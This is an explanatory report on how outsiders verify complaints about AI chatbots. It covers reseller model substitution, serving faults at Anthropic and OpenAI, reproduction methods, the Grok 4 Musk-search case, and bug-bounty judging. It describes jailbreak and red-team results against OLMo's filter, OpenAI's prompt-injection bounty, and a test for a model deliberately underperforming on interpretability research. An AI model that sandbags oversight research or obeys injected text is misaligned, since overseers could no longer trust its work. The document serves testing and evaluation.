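Some people can't use official APIs because of their location or the price, so they buy access from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, which they called A, E and H. They used LLMmap, a program that asks a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a database of known models.

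In 11 of 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

| Advertised model | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

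Random errors can't explain so many mismatches. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, which would mean less than one false alarm among 24 endpoints, but the trial covered only three advertised models. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one. A reseller has little reason to give customers more than they paid for, so those cases may be LLMmap errors or careless configuration. Zhang and colleagues say a match supports a conclusion about the model's identity but doesn't prove it, and can't establish the reseller's intent.

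The trial also used the MMD test, which missed 19% of the substitutions. The test is more likely to miss a substitute whose output is similar to the original model's.

An endpoint can pass an identity test and still work badly. LLMmap correctly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was only about 37% through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google's API. The study could not identify the cause.

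Someone who checks a report of harmful behaviour through a reseller could also dismiss a genuine report or confirm a false one. When the team used a jailbreak that scrambles the letters of a harmful request, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average harmfulness score was 0.90 out of 1 through Google's API, but about 0.67 through the resellers. With another jailbreak, GPT-5 mini scored higher through reseller A (0.04) than through OpenAI's API (0.02).

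### Moonshot's checks of Kimi hosts

Moonshot AI checks how well other companies host its open-weight models. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it. The verifier sends a host a fixed set of prompts. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it then compares the host's tool calls and reasons for ending each response with those of Moonshot's own API. This test would have exposed the vLLM faults, even though the weights were correct.

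Moonshot released a broader set of six checks alongside Kimi K2.6. The first checks whether the host enforces the required settings, and a host that fails it does not proceed to the others. The others test image input, tool calls, programming and long answers to maths problems. Moonshot uses long answers because they reveal quantization damage and caching faults that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

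Moonshot AI also plans a public ranking of hosts. It sells access to Kimi through its own API, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other hosts do worse. But it has published most of the test code, so other people can repeat those comparisons.

### Closed models and configuration fingerprints

Nobody outside the company that develops a closed model has a trusted copy of it. An outsider can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's API, but can test the developer's API only against its own earlier responses. That second test can show that something changed, but not which version was the right one.

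Token probabilities make regular monitoring cheap. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months in 2025 and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each response. They averaged these over 24 requests to reduce numerical noise, then compared each average with the next. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for hourly MMD tests. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned token probabilities.

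The team found 37 large changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected an unchanging system. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so there is about a 7% chance of such a change in the month between a report and a test of it. Fireworks had nine changes across 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

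Hourly monitoring can also work without token probabilities. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), researchers changed a model they were hosting while a separate program monitored its responses. The program detected most changes within an hour, but it needed 18 hourly checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

OpenAI's API can return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration that produced the response. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between March and May 2026. The most common code for each name appeared in only 7.2% to 18.8% of responses, so two random requests to the same model name would share a code less than 19% of the time. Even a dated snapshot could run in more than one configuration.

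A new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean different answers, because it may reflect a server or software change that has little effect on the text. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the share of trials in which GPT-4.1 mini executed a tool call ranged from 4% to 50% across three fingerprints. But the requests under each fingerprint also came from different experimental conditions, and the 50% rests on only 22 trials, so these figures don't show that the configuration mattered. A fair test would send the same prompts many times and compare the failure rate for each fingerprint.

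Without a test of which model an endpoint serves, researchers can only record which model they requested. Jhang (2026) does this for the preregistered study in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* and warns that changes in the providers' routing could have gone unnoticed.

### Faults at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company can also serve the right model badly. In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual feedback. It began investigating in late August and found three separate faults.

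| Fault | Models affected | Dates in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; main fix September 4 | Worse responses |
| A wrong setting disrupted token generation | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, obvious errors in code |
| A search for the most likely tokens sometimes failed | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From August 25; fixes September 4 and 12 | The most likely token could go missing |

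The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages usually went there too, so one user could get a series of bad answers while another got none. The fault affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service at its peak, and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Someone who checked a complaint through Google's service would almost certainly have missed the fault.

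The third fault was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on which operations had run earlier or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a benchmark score may barely change. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints increased sharply on August 29, the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

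Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of high demand. Outsiders can't verify this, but stray Thai characters in the output look much more like a software fault than a deliberate cut in quality. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems customers use. It also said users' specific examples had helped it isolate the faults.

A similar but more obvious fault affected ChatGPT in February 2024. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) describes screenshots in which the chatbot invented words, drifted into Spanish or repeated "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. In its incident report, OpenAI attributed the fault to an optimization that had caused the software to calculate wrong results on some GPU configurations. Some users had guessed that OpenAI had raised the temperature, which was reasonable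 because a very high temperature can produce this kind of text. The screenshots were good evidence of a fault in token selection, but they couldn't show the cause. By late the next morning, OpenAI's status page listed all systems as working, so anyone who tried to reproduce the nonsense after that would probably have failed.

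## Checking a claim step by step

User reports often mix an observation with an explanation. For example, someone who writes "ChatGPT is sabotaging my research" is reporting a poor answer and attributing it to a motive. Other people can try to reproduce the answer, but nobody can see a motive in a chat. A checker therefore needs to find out whether the behaviour occurs, how often, and what makes it more or less common before looking for a cause.

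### Turning a post into a testable claim

The checker first saves the post, any shared chat and the exact text of the prompt, because people delete posts and companies can change a chatbot within days. The checker also records the date, the product, the user's plan and the model label. Only the user can supply details about earlier messages, saved memory and custom instructions, so it helps to ask while they still remember.

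The next step is to restate the report as a claim about a particular system and define what counts as a failure. The definition can change the result, as answers about the seahorse emoji show. There is no such emoji, but in September 2025 users posted that ChatGPT kept trying to produce one. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a public test inspired by one of those posts, includes a response in which Mistral Small 3.2 answered "Yes!", printed a unicorn, and then correctly stated that there was no seahorse emoji. This response fails if any claim that the emoji exists counts as a failure, but passes if only the conclusion matters.

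SeahorseBench handles this by checking each response against several fixed questions, including whether it initially suggests that the emoji exists, whether it insists more than once, and whether it ends by concluding that there is none. A checker should choose the rule before reading any responses, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever rule confirms the report.

### Repeating the prompt and measuring the rate

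The checker then sends the exact prompt on the same platform from fresh accounts, which have no memory or custom instructions. If the behaviour appears, it doesn't depend on the original user's history. If it doesn't appear, that history may have caused the original behaviour, and the user can test this by repeating the prompt with memory turned off. The checker uses the same platform because API results may not carry over to the app, as Anthropic warned about its API tests of OpenAI's models.

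Once the behaviour has appeared, the checker measures its failure rate on a recorded version, with enough runs for the claim. The number of runs has to be fixed in advance. Some people instead keep trying until the model fails and then report "one failure in k tries", which exaggerates the rate. If the true rate is p, the average of 1/k is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For a true rate of 10%, this gives 26%. The original post shouldn't count as one of the runs, because the user probably wouldn't have posted a normal answer.

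Repeated runs are usually cheap for short questions. One release of SeahorseBench made 360 API calls, which cost 61 cents.

### Varying the wording and adding control prompts

A failure on one wording may come from an odd phrase, so the checker tries other wordings of the same request. The checker also runs a control prompt, which leaves out the supposed cause of the failure and keeps everything else as similar as possible. If a user claims that a chatbot gives worse legal advice to women, for example, the control is the same question from a man. Without it, the checker might blame bad advice on the user's sex even if men get equally bad advice.

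Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher, tested whether models can detect changes to their own internal numbers. When she made an extremely strong change and asked the model whether it had detected one, it answered "yes" about half the time. But it also answered "yes" about half the time to unrelated control questions, so she did not count those answers as detection. At the much lower strength used in her experiments, the control answers stayed nearly normal.

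Control prompts can also test whether a company has trained a model for one famous question. Simon Willison has long asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and people have wondered whether AI companies train for this. Dylan Castillo tested this by combining eight animals with six vehicles (Willison, 2026). He ran each of the 48 prompts three times on seven models, for a total of 1,008 drawings, and used two other models to help evaluate them.

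Special training should make pelicans on bicycles better than one would expect from the quality of a model's pelicans and bicycles in general. A checker can calculate this as

(pelican on bicycle − pelican on other vehicles) − (other animals on bicycle − other animals on other vehicles)

In an invented example, a model's drawings of pelicans score 7 on bicycles and 5 on other vehicles, while its drawings of other animals score 6 on bicycles and 5 on other vehicles. Scores are two points higher on bicycles for pelicans and one point higher for other animals, so only the difference, (7 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 1 point, needs an explanation specific to pelicans on bicycles.

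Castillo found no evidence of special training. He had only three drawings of the original prompt per model, so he could have missed a small advantage. The test also could not have detected training on many combinations of animals and vehicles, because that would have improved the control drawings too.

### Comparing versions and hiding the labels

Many reports claim that an update made a model worse, but the user is often comparing the new version with a memory of the old one. The checker can run the same prompts on both snapshots at the same reasoning effort, and on larger and smaller models from the same family. It is best to alternate between the two snapshots instead of testing them on different days, so that a temporary server fault affects both. If the old snapshot fails just as often, the update didn't cause the problem.

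People who expect the new version to be worse may judge its unclear answers more harshly. To prevent this, someone else can remove the model names and shuffle the responses before passing them to the scorer, who sees the names only after marking every response. The responses may still contain clues. If the test compares medical and non-medical descriptions, for instance, that person also has to remove phrases such as "For your medical question".

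Blind scoring matters less when the scoring rule leaves no room for judgement. A program that counts the word "goblin" counts it the same way whichever model wrote the text. Someone still has to check that the count measures the right thing, because the word is sometimes appropriate, as in a fantasy story.

### Looking for a cause

Behavioural tests can narrow down the possible causes of a behaviour, but the explanation may lie in the model's internal calculations or its training. Outsiders can study the internal calculations only if they have the weights. The logit lens is a common tool for this. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using OpenAI's GPT-2.

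A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a table of numbers, W, to get a score for each possible next token. The logit lens does the same with the hidden state from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W × h)

where h is the hidden state after a standard rescaling step. The result shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

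The lens can suggest an explanation but doesn't prove it. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used it to study why some models reason in Japanese and calls the results "suggestive rather than causal evidence". The researchers could separate English from non-English tokens, but not Japanese from Chinese, because the two languages share many characters. For stronger evidence, a researcher can change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

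Finding nothing is also hard to interpret, because the lens may have missed something that was there. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) addressed this by adding a case where the lens should find something. In one model with a hidden harmful behaviour involving fish, the researchers looked for words about fish and poison among the lens's 100 highest-ranked tokens. They found none in the model's internal response to a neutral prompt, but ten when they applied the lens to data that had to contain the topic. The topic is therefore more likely to have been absent in the neutral case.

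With a closed model, only the company can examine the weights, logs and training records. Outsiders can still help by publishing every run, including the normal answers and the prompt wordings that did not reproduce the behaviour. Readers can then recalculate the failure rate with a different definition of failure, and the company can look for a pattern in the dates and settings.

### How far three investigations went

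Few investigations include all these steps. The table compares the work on the seahorse emoji, a July 2025 check of Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, and OpenAI's 2026 explanation of why its models kept mentioning goblins. The seahorse column combines tests by several people.

| Step | Seahorse emoji | Grok 4 | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the original | Screenshot of a post | Video, shared chat and search record | Usage data |
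| Define failure | Fixed scoring questions | No formal rule | Counts of certain words |
| Repeat on the same platform | Yes, in ChatGPT | Yes, from a new account | Data came from ChatGPT itself |
| Measure the rate | Yes, on several models | No | Yes, but published only as relative figures |
| Vary wording, add controls | One rewording | One rewording, some less sensitive topics | With and without one personality setting |
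| Compare models or versions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score blind | Little need, as the right answer is known | Little need, as the searches are visible | Little need for word counts |
| Look for a cause | Internal layers of a model | System prompt, then xAI's reply | Training rewards and data |
| Publish every run | Only some responses | The two main chats | No |

### The seahorse emoji

The post that prompted SeahorseBench appeared on X on September 6, 2025. In later checks, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, ChatGPT with GPT-5 went back and forth between yes and no while printing various emojis, and Claude did little better. Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

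Gemini and Meta AI also had information about a blog post on the phenomenon, so their answers may have come from the publicity. A later correct answer to this question is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer invents emojis. To test that, a checker would need to ask about other nonexistent emojis that haven't been in the news.

In the blog post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, Vogel put the question to several models repeatedly, then used the logit lens to look inside one. Her explanation is that the middle layers combine the ideas of "seahorse" and "emoji", just as they would combine "horse" and "emoji" before printing a horse emoji. But the last step can choose only from tokens that exist, so it picks a near match, such as a horse or a fish. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model continues with a correction and another attempt.

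This explains the loop well, but the evidence, a reading of the internal layers, is only suggestive. It also doesn't directly show what happened in ChatGPT, because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-5's layers.

*LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons from Vogel's post why the models respond as if the emoji exists. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the models may have learned the mistake from them. The models may also be generalising from the many other sea animals that have emojis. A proposal for the emoji, rejected in 2018, may have added to the confusion.

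A checker could separate these two reasons with control prompts about other sea animals that have no emoji and for which nobody claims to remember one. Models that copy people's false memories should answer these correctly, while models that are generalizing should wrongly answer yes. The test also needs some emojis that exist and some absurd ones that don't, to detect a model that answers yes to everything.

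The wording may matter too. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, GPT-5 answered that there was a dedicated emoji. In Opper's *Is there a sea horse emoji?*, where the prompt spelled the animal as two words and included a request to print the emoji if it existed, GPT-5 correctly answered no. Each wording got only one answer, so the difference could easily be chance.

SeahorseBench did its repeated runs through APIs, so its results can't show how often ChatGPT users saw the loop. They are better evidence that several models shared the underlying false belief.

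### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Willison (2025, *Grok*) paid for a new account to check other users' reports about Grok 4, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. He asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Willison published the full record of its visible reasoning and a link to the chat.

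One attempt showed that Grok could search for Musk's views on an account with no history, but not how often it did so. Willison had seen two other examples of this search, and a screenshot in which Grok instead looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Three of these four cases involved a search for Musk's views, but that doesn't mean the failure rate was 75%, because people were more likely to post those searches than ordinary ones.

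The data scientist Jeremy Howard, whose video led Willison to test Grok, reported that it did not check Musk's opinion on less sensitive topics, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*. The Decoder described similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. These reports suggest that the behaviour was not limited to one question about Israel, though they don't include the number of runs.

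Willison also tried a wording that another user had suggested, replacing "Who do you support" with "Who should one support". Grok gave a long answer with a table comparing both sides, despite the one-word limit. This fits the idea that asking for Grok's own opinion triggered the search. But he ran each wording only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

The obvious explanation was that xAI had told Grok to follow Musk, so Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and search instructions. Neither mentioned Musk. This was not conclusive, because a model can misquote its instructions, but Grok usually seemed willing to repeat them. Willison guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and searched for Musk's opinion because it had none of its own. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

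xAI's reply four days later largely agreed with him. In the statement that Willison quotes, the company explained that Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. The visible reasoning had given a slightly different motive, that Musk's view could provide context because of his influence. Outsiders can verify the search but not either explanation of it.

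The company then added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate change told it not to search for or trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences. After that, anyone who repeated the prompt was using a different system. Twenty normal answers in August would have been evidence that the fix worked, but they would not have cast doubt on the July screenshots.

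### The goblins in OpenAI's models

Some faults are too minor to confirm from one response. A single goblin metaphor in a chatbot's answer is harmless, for example, and only a count across many answers can show that the chatbot uses them too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced scattered complaints to a likely cause.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for stock phrases, and a safety researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins and gremlins asked it to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying counts. A rise of 175% could be from four mentions per million responses to 11, or from four per thousand to 11, and users would see the word far more often in the second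 case.

The complaints increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so goblins were about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the personality was responsible. People chose it themselves, and they may also have been more likely to ask about fantasy games.

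Training data gave OpenAI a better comparison, because it could compare responses to the same task that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. That could be 16 datasets out of 21 or 160 out of 210, and the latter would be much more evidence.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in responses without it. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to those without it. Some of the model's own responses had probably gone back into later training data. A search of GPT-5.5's data found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar stock words.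 Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, which shows why a checker has to read some of the responses behind a word count.

Later events support this account. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the system prompt can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The strongest test would compare two models trained identically except for the reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data for future training, but its article gives no result from such a comparison.

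In the meantime, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool, not to mention goblins. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* describes how users found and shared this instruction before the company explained it. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders could give both set-ups the same tasks and count how often goblins appeared in each. Companies rarely make this kind of comparison so easy.

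### Designing a test for the interpretability complaint

A complaint from June 2026 is harder to settle. A user claimed that ChatGPT did worse on tasks they described as interpretability research, the study of how AI models work internally. Some people may read this as a claim that the model deliberately resists being studied.

The complaint could be true for a dull reason. Interpretability tasks may simply be harder than the other tasks the user had tried. A fair test therefore has to keep the task the same and change only its description. For example, the checker could give the model a faulty program and ask for a correction, after one of these sentences:

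- "This is part of an interpretability research project."
- "This is part of a software maintenance project."

The checker would prepare 100 such tasks with answers that a program can check, and run each under both descriptions in separate new chats. For each task, the checker should randomize the order of the two runs and do them within a few minutes of each other, at the same settings. If the app shows which model answered, the checker should record it. A control description from another field, such as "a linguistics research project", would show whether any mention of research has the same effect.

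This is a paired test, because every response has a partner that dealt with the same task. The following results are invented.

| | Correct under the neutral description | Failed under the neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under the research description | 36 | 6 |
| Failed under the research description | 18 | 40 |

The model failed 58 tasks under the research description and 46 under the neutral one. The 76 tasks with the same result both times don't help to decide which description is worse. Of the other 24, the model failed 18 only under the research description and 6 only under the neutral one.

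McNemar's test asks how often chance alone would produce such an uneven split. If the description makes no difference, each of the 24 pairs is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of six or fewer on the neutral side is

[C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ = 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.011

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 24. An equally uneven split in the other direction would also have counted as a difference, so the exact p-value is twice this, or about 0.02.

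Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes differences in difficulty between tasks. If a checker treated the same results as two unrelated groups of 100, with 58 failures in one and 46 in the other, the p-value would be about 0.1.

The estimated effect is 12 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 3 to 21 points. This is good evidence of some effect, but its size is uncertain. The p-value is also valid only if the checker planned just this comparison. Someone who tried 20 harmless descriptions and reported the worst would have about a 37% chance of finding at least one p-value this low. The best remedy is to repeat the test with new tasks and the same two descriptions.

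Even repeating the result would not show that the model intended to fail. The word "interpretability" might lead the model to write a long explanation and skip the correction, or cause the app to send the request to a smaller model. A safety filter might also react to the word. The control description would help test some of these explanations, and an API test of a single snapshot would largely rule out a switch between models.

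Evidence of intent would have to be more specific than a difference in failure rates. The evidence would be much stronger if the model repeatedly identified the right correction in its reasoning, wrote there that the research should not succeed, and then gave a wrong answer, though visible reasoning doesn't always reflect the actual cause. A consistent habit doesn't by itself show intent. OpenAI's training produced the goblin habit, which was consistent and measurable, although nobody at the company had wanted it.

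A result with no difference would also have limits. If 12 pairs had fallen on each side, a large effect on this kind of task would be unlikely. The model might still do worse on real interpretability work or in long conversations, and the version available in June might have done worse on this task.

### When the original version is gone

If a checker cannot reproduce a failure on a new version, the report may have been wrong or the company may have fixed the problem. How much the result counts against the report depends on how likely a fix is. Let p be the failure rate that the report implies, n the number of runs, and c the chance that a later change has removed the behaviour. If the report was right, the chance of seeing n normal answers is

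c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

In an invented example, the checker initially thinks the report is as likely to be right as wrong, the implied failure rate is 10%, and 50 runs all go well. If the system can't have changed, c is 0, and the formula gives a 0.5% chance of 50 normal answers if the report was right. Those answers were certain if the report was wrong, so the probability that it was right drops from 50% to about 0.5%. But if there is a 60% chance that an update removed the behaviour, the formula gives about 60%, and the probability that the report was right drops only to 38%. More runs would hardly change this, because they can't show what the old version did.

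At that point, older evidence is more useful than new runs. The checker can look for shared chats from before the change, other people's dated tests, or an old model snapshot in the API. A company's fix can also be evidence. xAI's new instruction about Musk would make little sense if Grok had never searched for his views.

Testing a different model because the original is unavailable has a similar problem. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a failed attempt to reproduce, in an open-weight model, an ability that a researcher had reported in closed Claude models. The post concludes only that the ability isn't a general property of large models that have had further training, not that the original result was false. Anyone reporting a failed check of a user report should likewise name the version and date the check covers, and describe the behaviour on the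 original version as unconfirmed if nobody can run that version any more.

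## How developers accept or reject reports

A developer that receives a user report must decide whether the behaviour is a fault worth fixing or paying for. One of the few detailed public accounts of these decisions comes from an exercise in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. For two days, visitors looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel from the institute and its partners judged their reports.

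### The OLMo exercise

The 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, describe the exercise from the judges' side. The institute has released newer models since then, but the same difficulties would arise with any chatbot. The judges used three criteria:

- Significance: does the problem matter?
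- Evidence: do the data support the claim?
- Consistency: does the behaviour conflict with the model's documentation?

For the third criterion, the organizers had to define what OLMo was supposed to do, so they added a statement of intent to its model card, a document that describes a model and its intended uses. Developers often publish benchmark scores in model cards, but a score alone doesn't define a fault. If a model scores 90% on a legal exam, a wrong legal answer could be one of the expected 10% or a sign that nobody should use the model for legal advice. The organizers deliberately promised too much in the statement, including support for all common uses of a language model, to give participants plenty of claims to disprove.

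One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the policy researcher, noticed that this promise seemed to cover legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the judges changed the model card to exclude that use. The report succeeded without any change to the model, so someone who hadn't read the new card could still have received the same bad advice.

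The consistency criterion also favours developers who promise little, because nobody can show a conflict with a claim the developer never made. A developer could instead list permitted uses and treat everything else as unsupported. McGregor and colleagues think the best solution is probably to list both permitted and excluded uses. They also suggest that a developer with no experts to judge reports in a field, such as medicine, should consider excluding that field and training the model to refuse questions about it.

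### Why the judges rejected single prompts

Most participants tried to get harmful answers past OLMo's safety filter, WildGuard, and many submitted a single prompt that had worked. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the report gave one more example of a known weakness without showing a systematic failure.

Any filter sometimes fails, so one failure may be consistent with the developer's own figures. Suppose a model card claims that a filter stops 98% of harmful prompts. Even if that is true, someone who tries 30 different harmful prompts has a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer. But if six of the 30 get through, the claim is very unlikely to hold for prompts of that kind, because a filter that stops 98% of them would let six or more through in only about one in 40,000 such tests.

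Participants were used to security bounties, where one working attack can be enough, and some found the rejections frustrating. On the first day, the judges introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting single prompt and a $500 bounty for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so at the end of the day the judges began requiring jailbreak reports to show a general failure and meet the $500 standard.

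McGregor and colleagues follow one participant, the "security engineer", through these changes. The judges first rejected his single prompts, then paid him several $50 bounties, then stopped accepting the kind of prompt he relied on. After several conversations with them, he produced systematic evidence and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have got that far without both the early payments and the stricter rule that followed. They recommend that developers ask for systematic evidence but also recognize single examples, within limits.

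### What the logs revealed

The software recorded every prompt and response, so participants could not mislead the judges by leaving out prompts that didn't produce a failure. For example, someone who sends 300 harmful prompts to a filter that stops 98% of them will get about six harmful answers. They could submit those six with 24 of the unsuccessful attempts and claim a failure rate of 20%, but the judges would see the other 270 attempts in the log. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data.

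The log could not include prompts that a participant had tried elsewhere, such as on a private copy of OLMo. It also couldn't show whether a response was harmful, which sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information or on local law and custom. Participants had no way to mark each response as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their judgement in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider such marks the most valuable feature a future event could add. The automatic scores they tried caused more confusion than they resolved.

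While processing the reports, the judges found that the filter's set-up was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system sent it to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal, and OLMo could fail to follow that instruction.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the filter flags 95% of harmful prompts and the model answers all the others. With a fixed refusal, 5% of harmful prompts get an answer. If the model instead ignores the instruction to refuse 10% of the time, the share rises to

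0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

or 14.5%. The filter and the model are the same in both cases, and only the connection between them has changed.

Participants could not see this connection. Their reports correctly described the system they used, but many failures depended on how the organizers had joined its parts. If the institute had retrained OLMo or WildGuard in response, it might have worked on the wrong part. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe the performance of the whole system.

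### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, paid for security vulnerabilities but not for unsafe model behaviour. The company said investigating such behaviour required extensive specialist research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. People could report unsafe behaviour through a separate form, usually without a reward. In its rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI still promised legal protection for research on model issues.

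On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty. One category covers cases where an attacker's text takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. The attacker might hide this text in a web page that the agent reads. OpenAI accepts a report in this category only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time.

The other categories have no percentage, but ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that every issue must be consistently reproducible, open to abuse by an attacker who could cause material harm, and fixable through clear steps. OpenAI decides the reward, up to $7,500 (SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular harms. Most user reports shared online would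 earn nothing because, like a wrong answer about a car wash, they involve no attacker and no serious harm.

In November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty, which covers vulnerabilities in its software, to as much as $172,000 with bonuses. The company pays extra for high-quality reports, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI said that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a bug and see when attackers can exploit it.

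### How well the 50% rule works

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many runs a report needs. Suppose someone tests an attack a fixed number of times and accepts the report if at least half of the runs succeed. The table shows how often this rule gives the wrong result.

| Number of runs | Attack with a true rate of 40% passes | Attack with a true rate of 60% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 17% |
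| 20 | 24% | 13% |
| 50 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | 2% |

With ten runs, the result in many cases near the threshold depends on chance. An attack that works exactly half the time meets the rule but would fail the test 38% of the time.

With a stricter pass mark, developers would wrongly accept fewer reports but wrongly reject more. An attack with a true success rate of 50% succeeds in at least eight of ten runs 5.5% of the time, and in at least nine only 1% of the time. A developer who wants strong evidence that the rate is above 50% would therefore need to require nine successes. But an attack with a true rate of 60% would fail that test 95% of the time.

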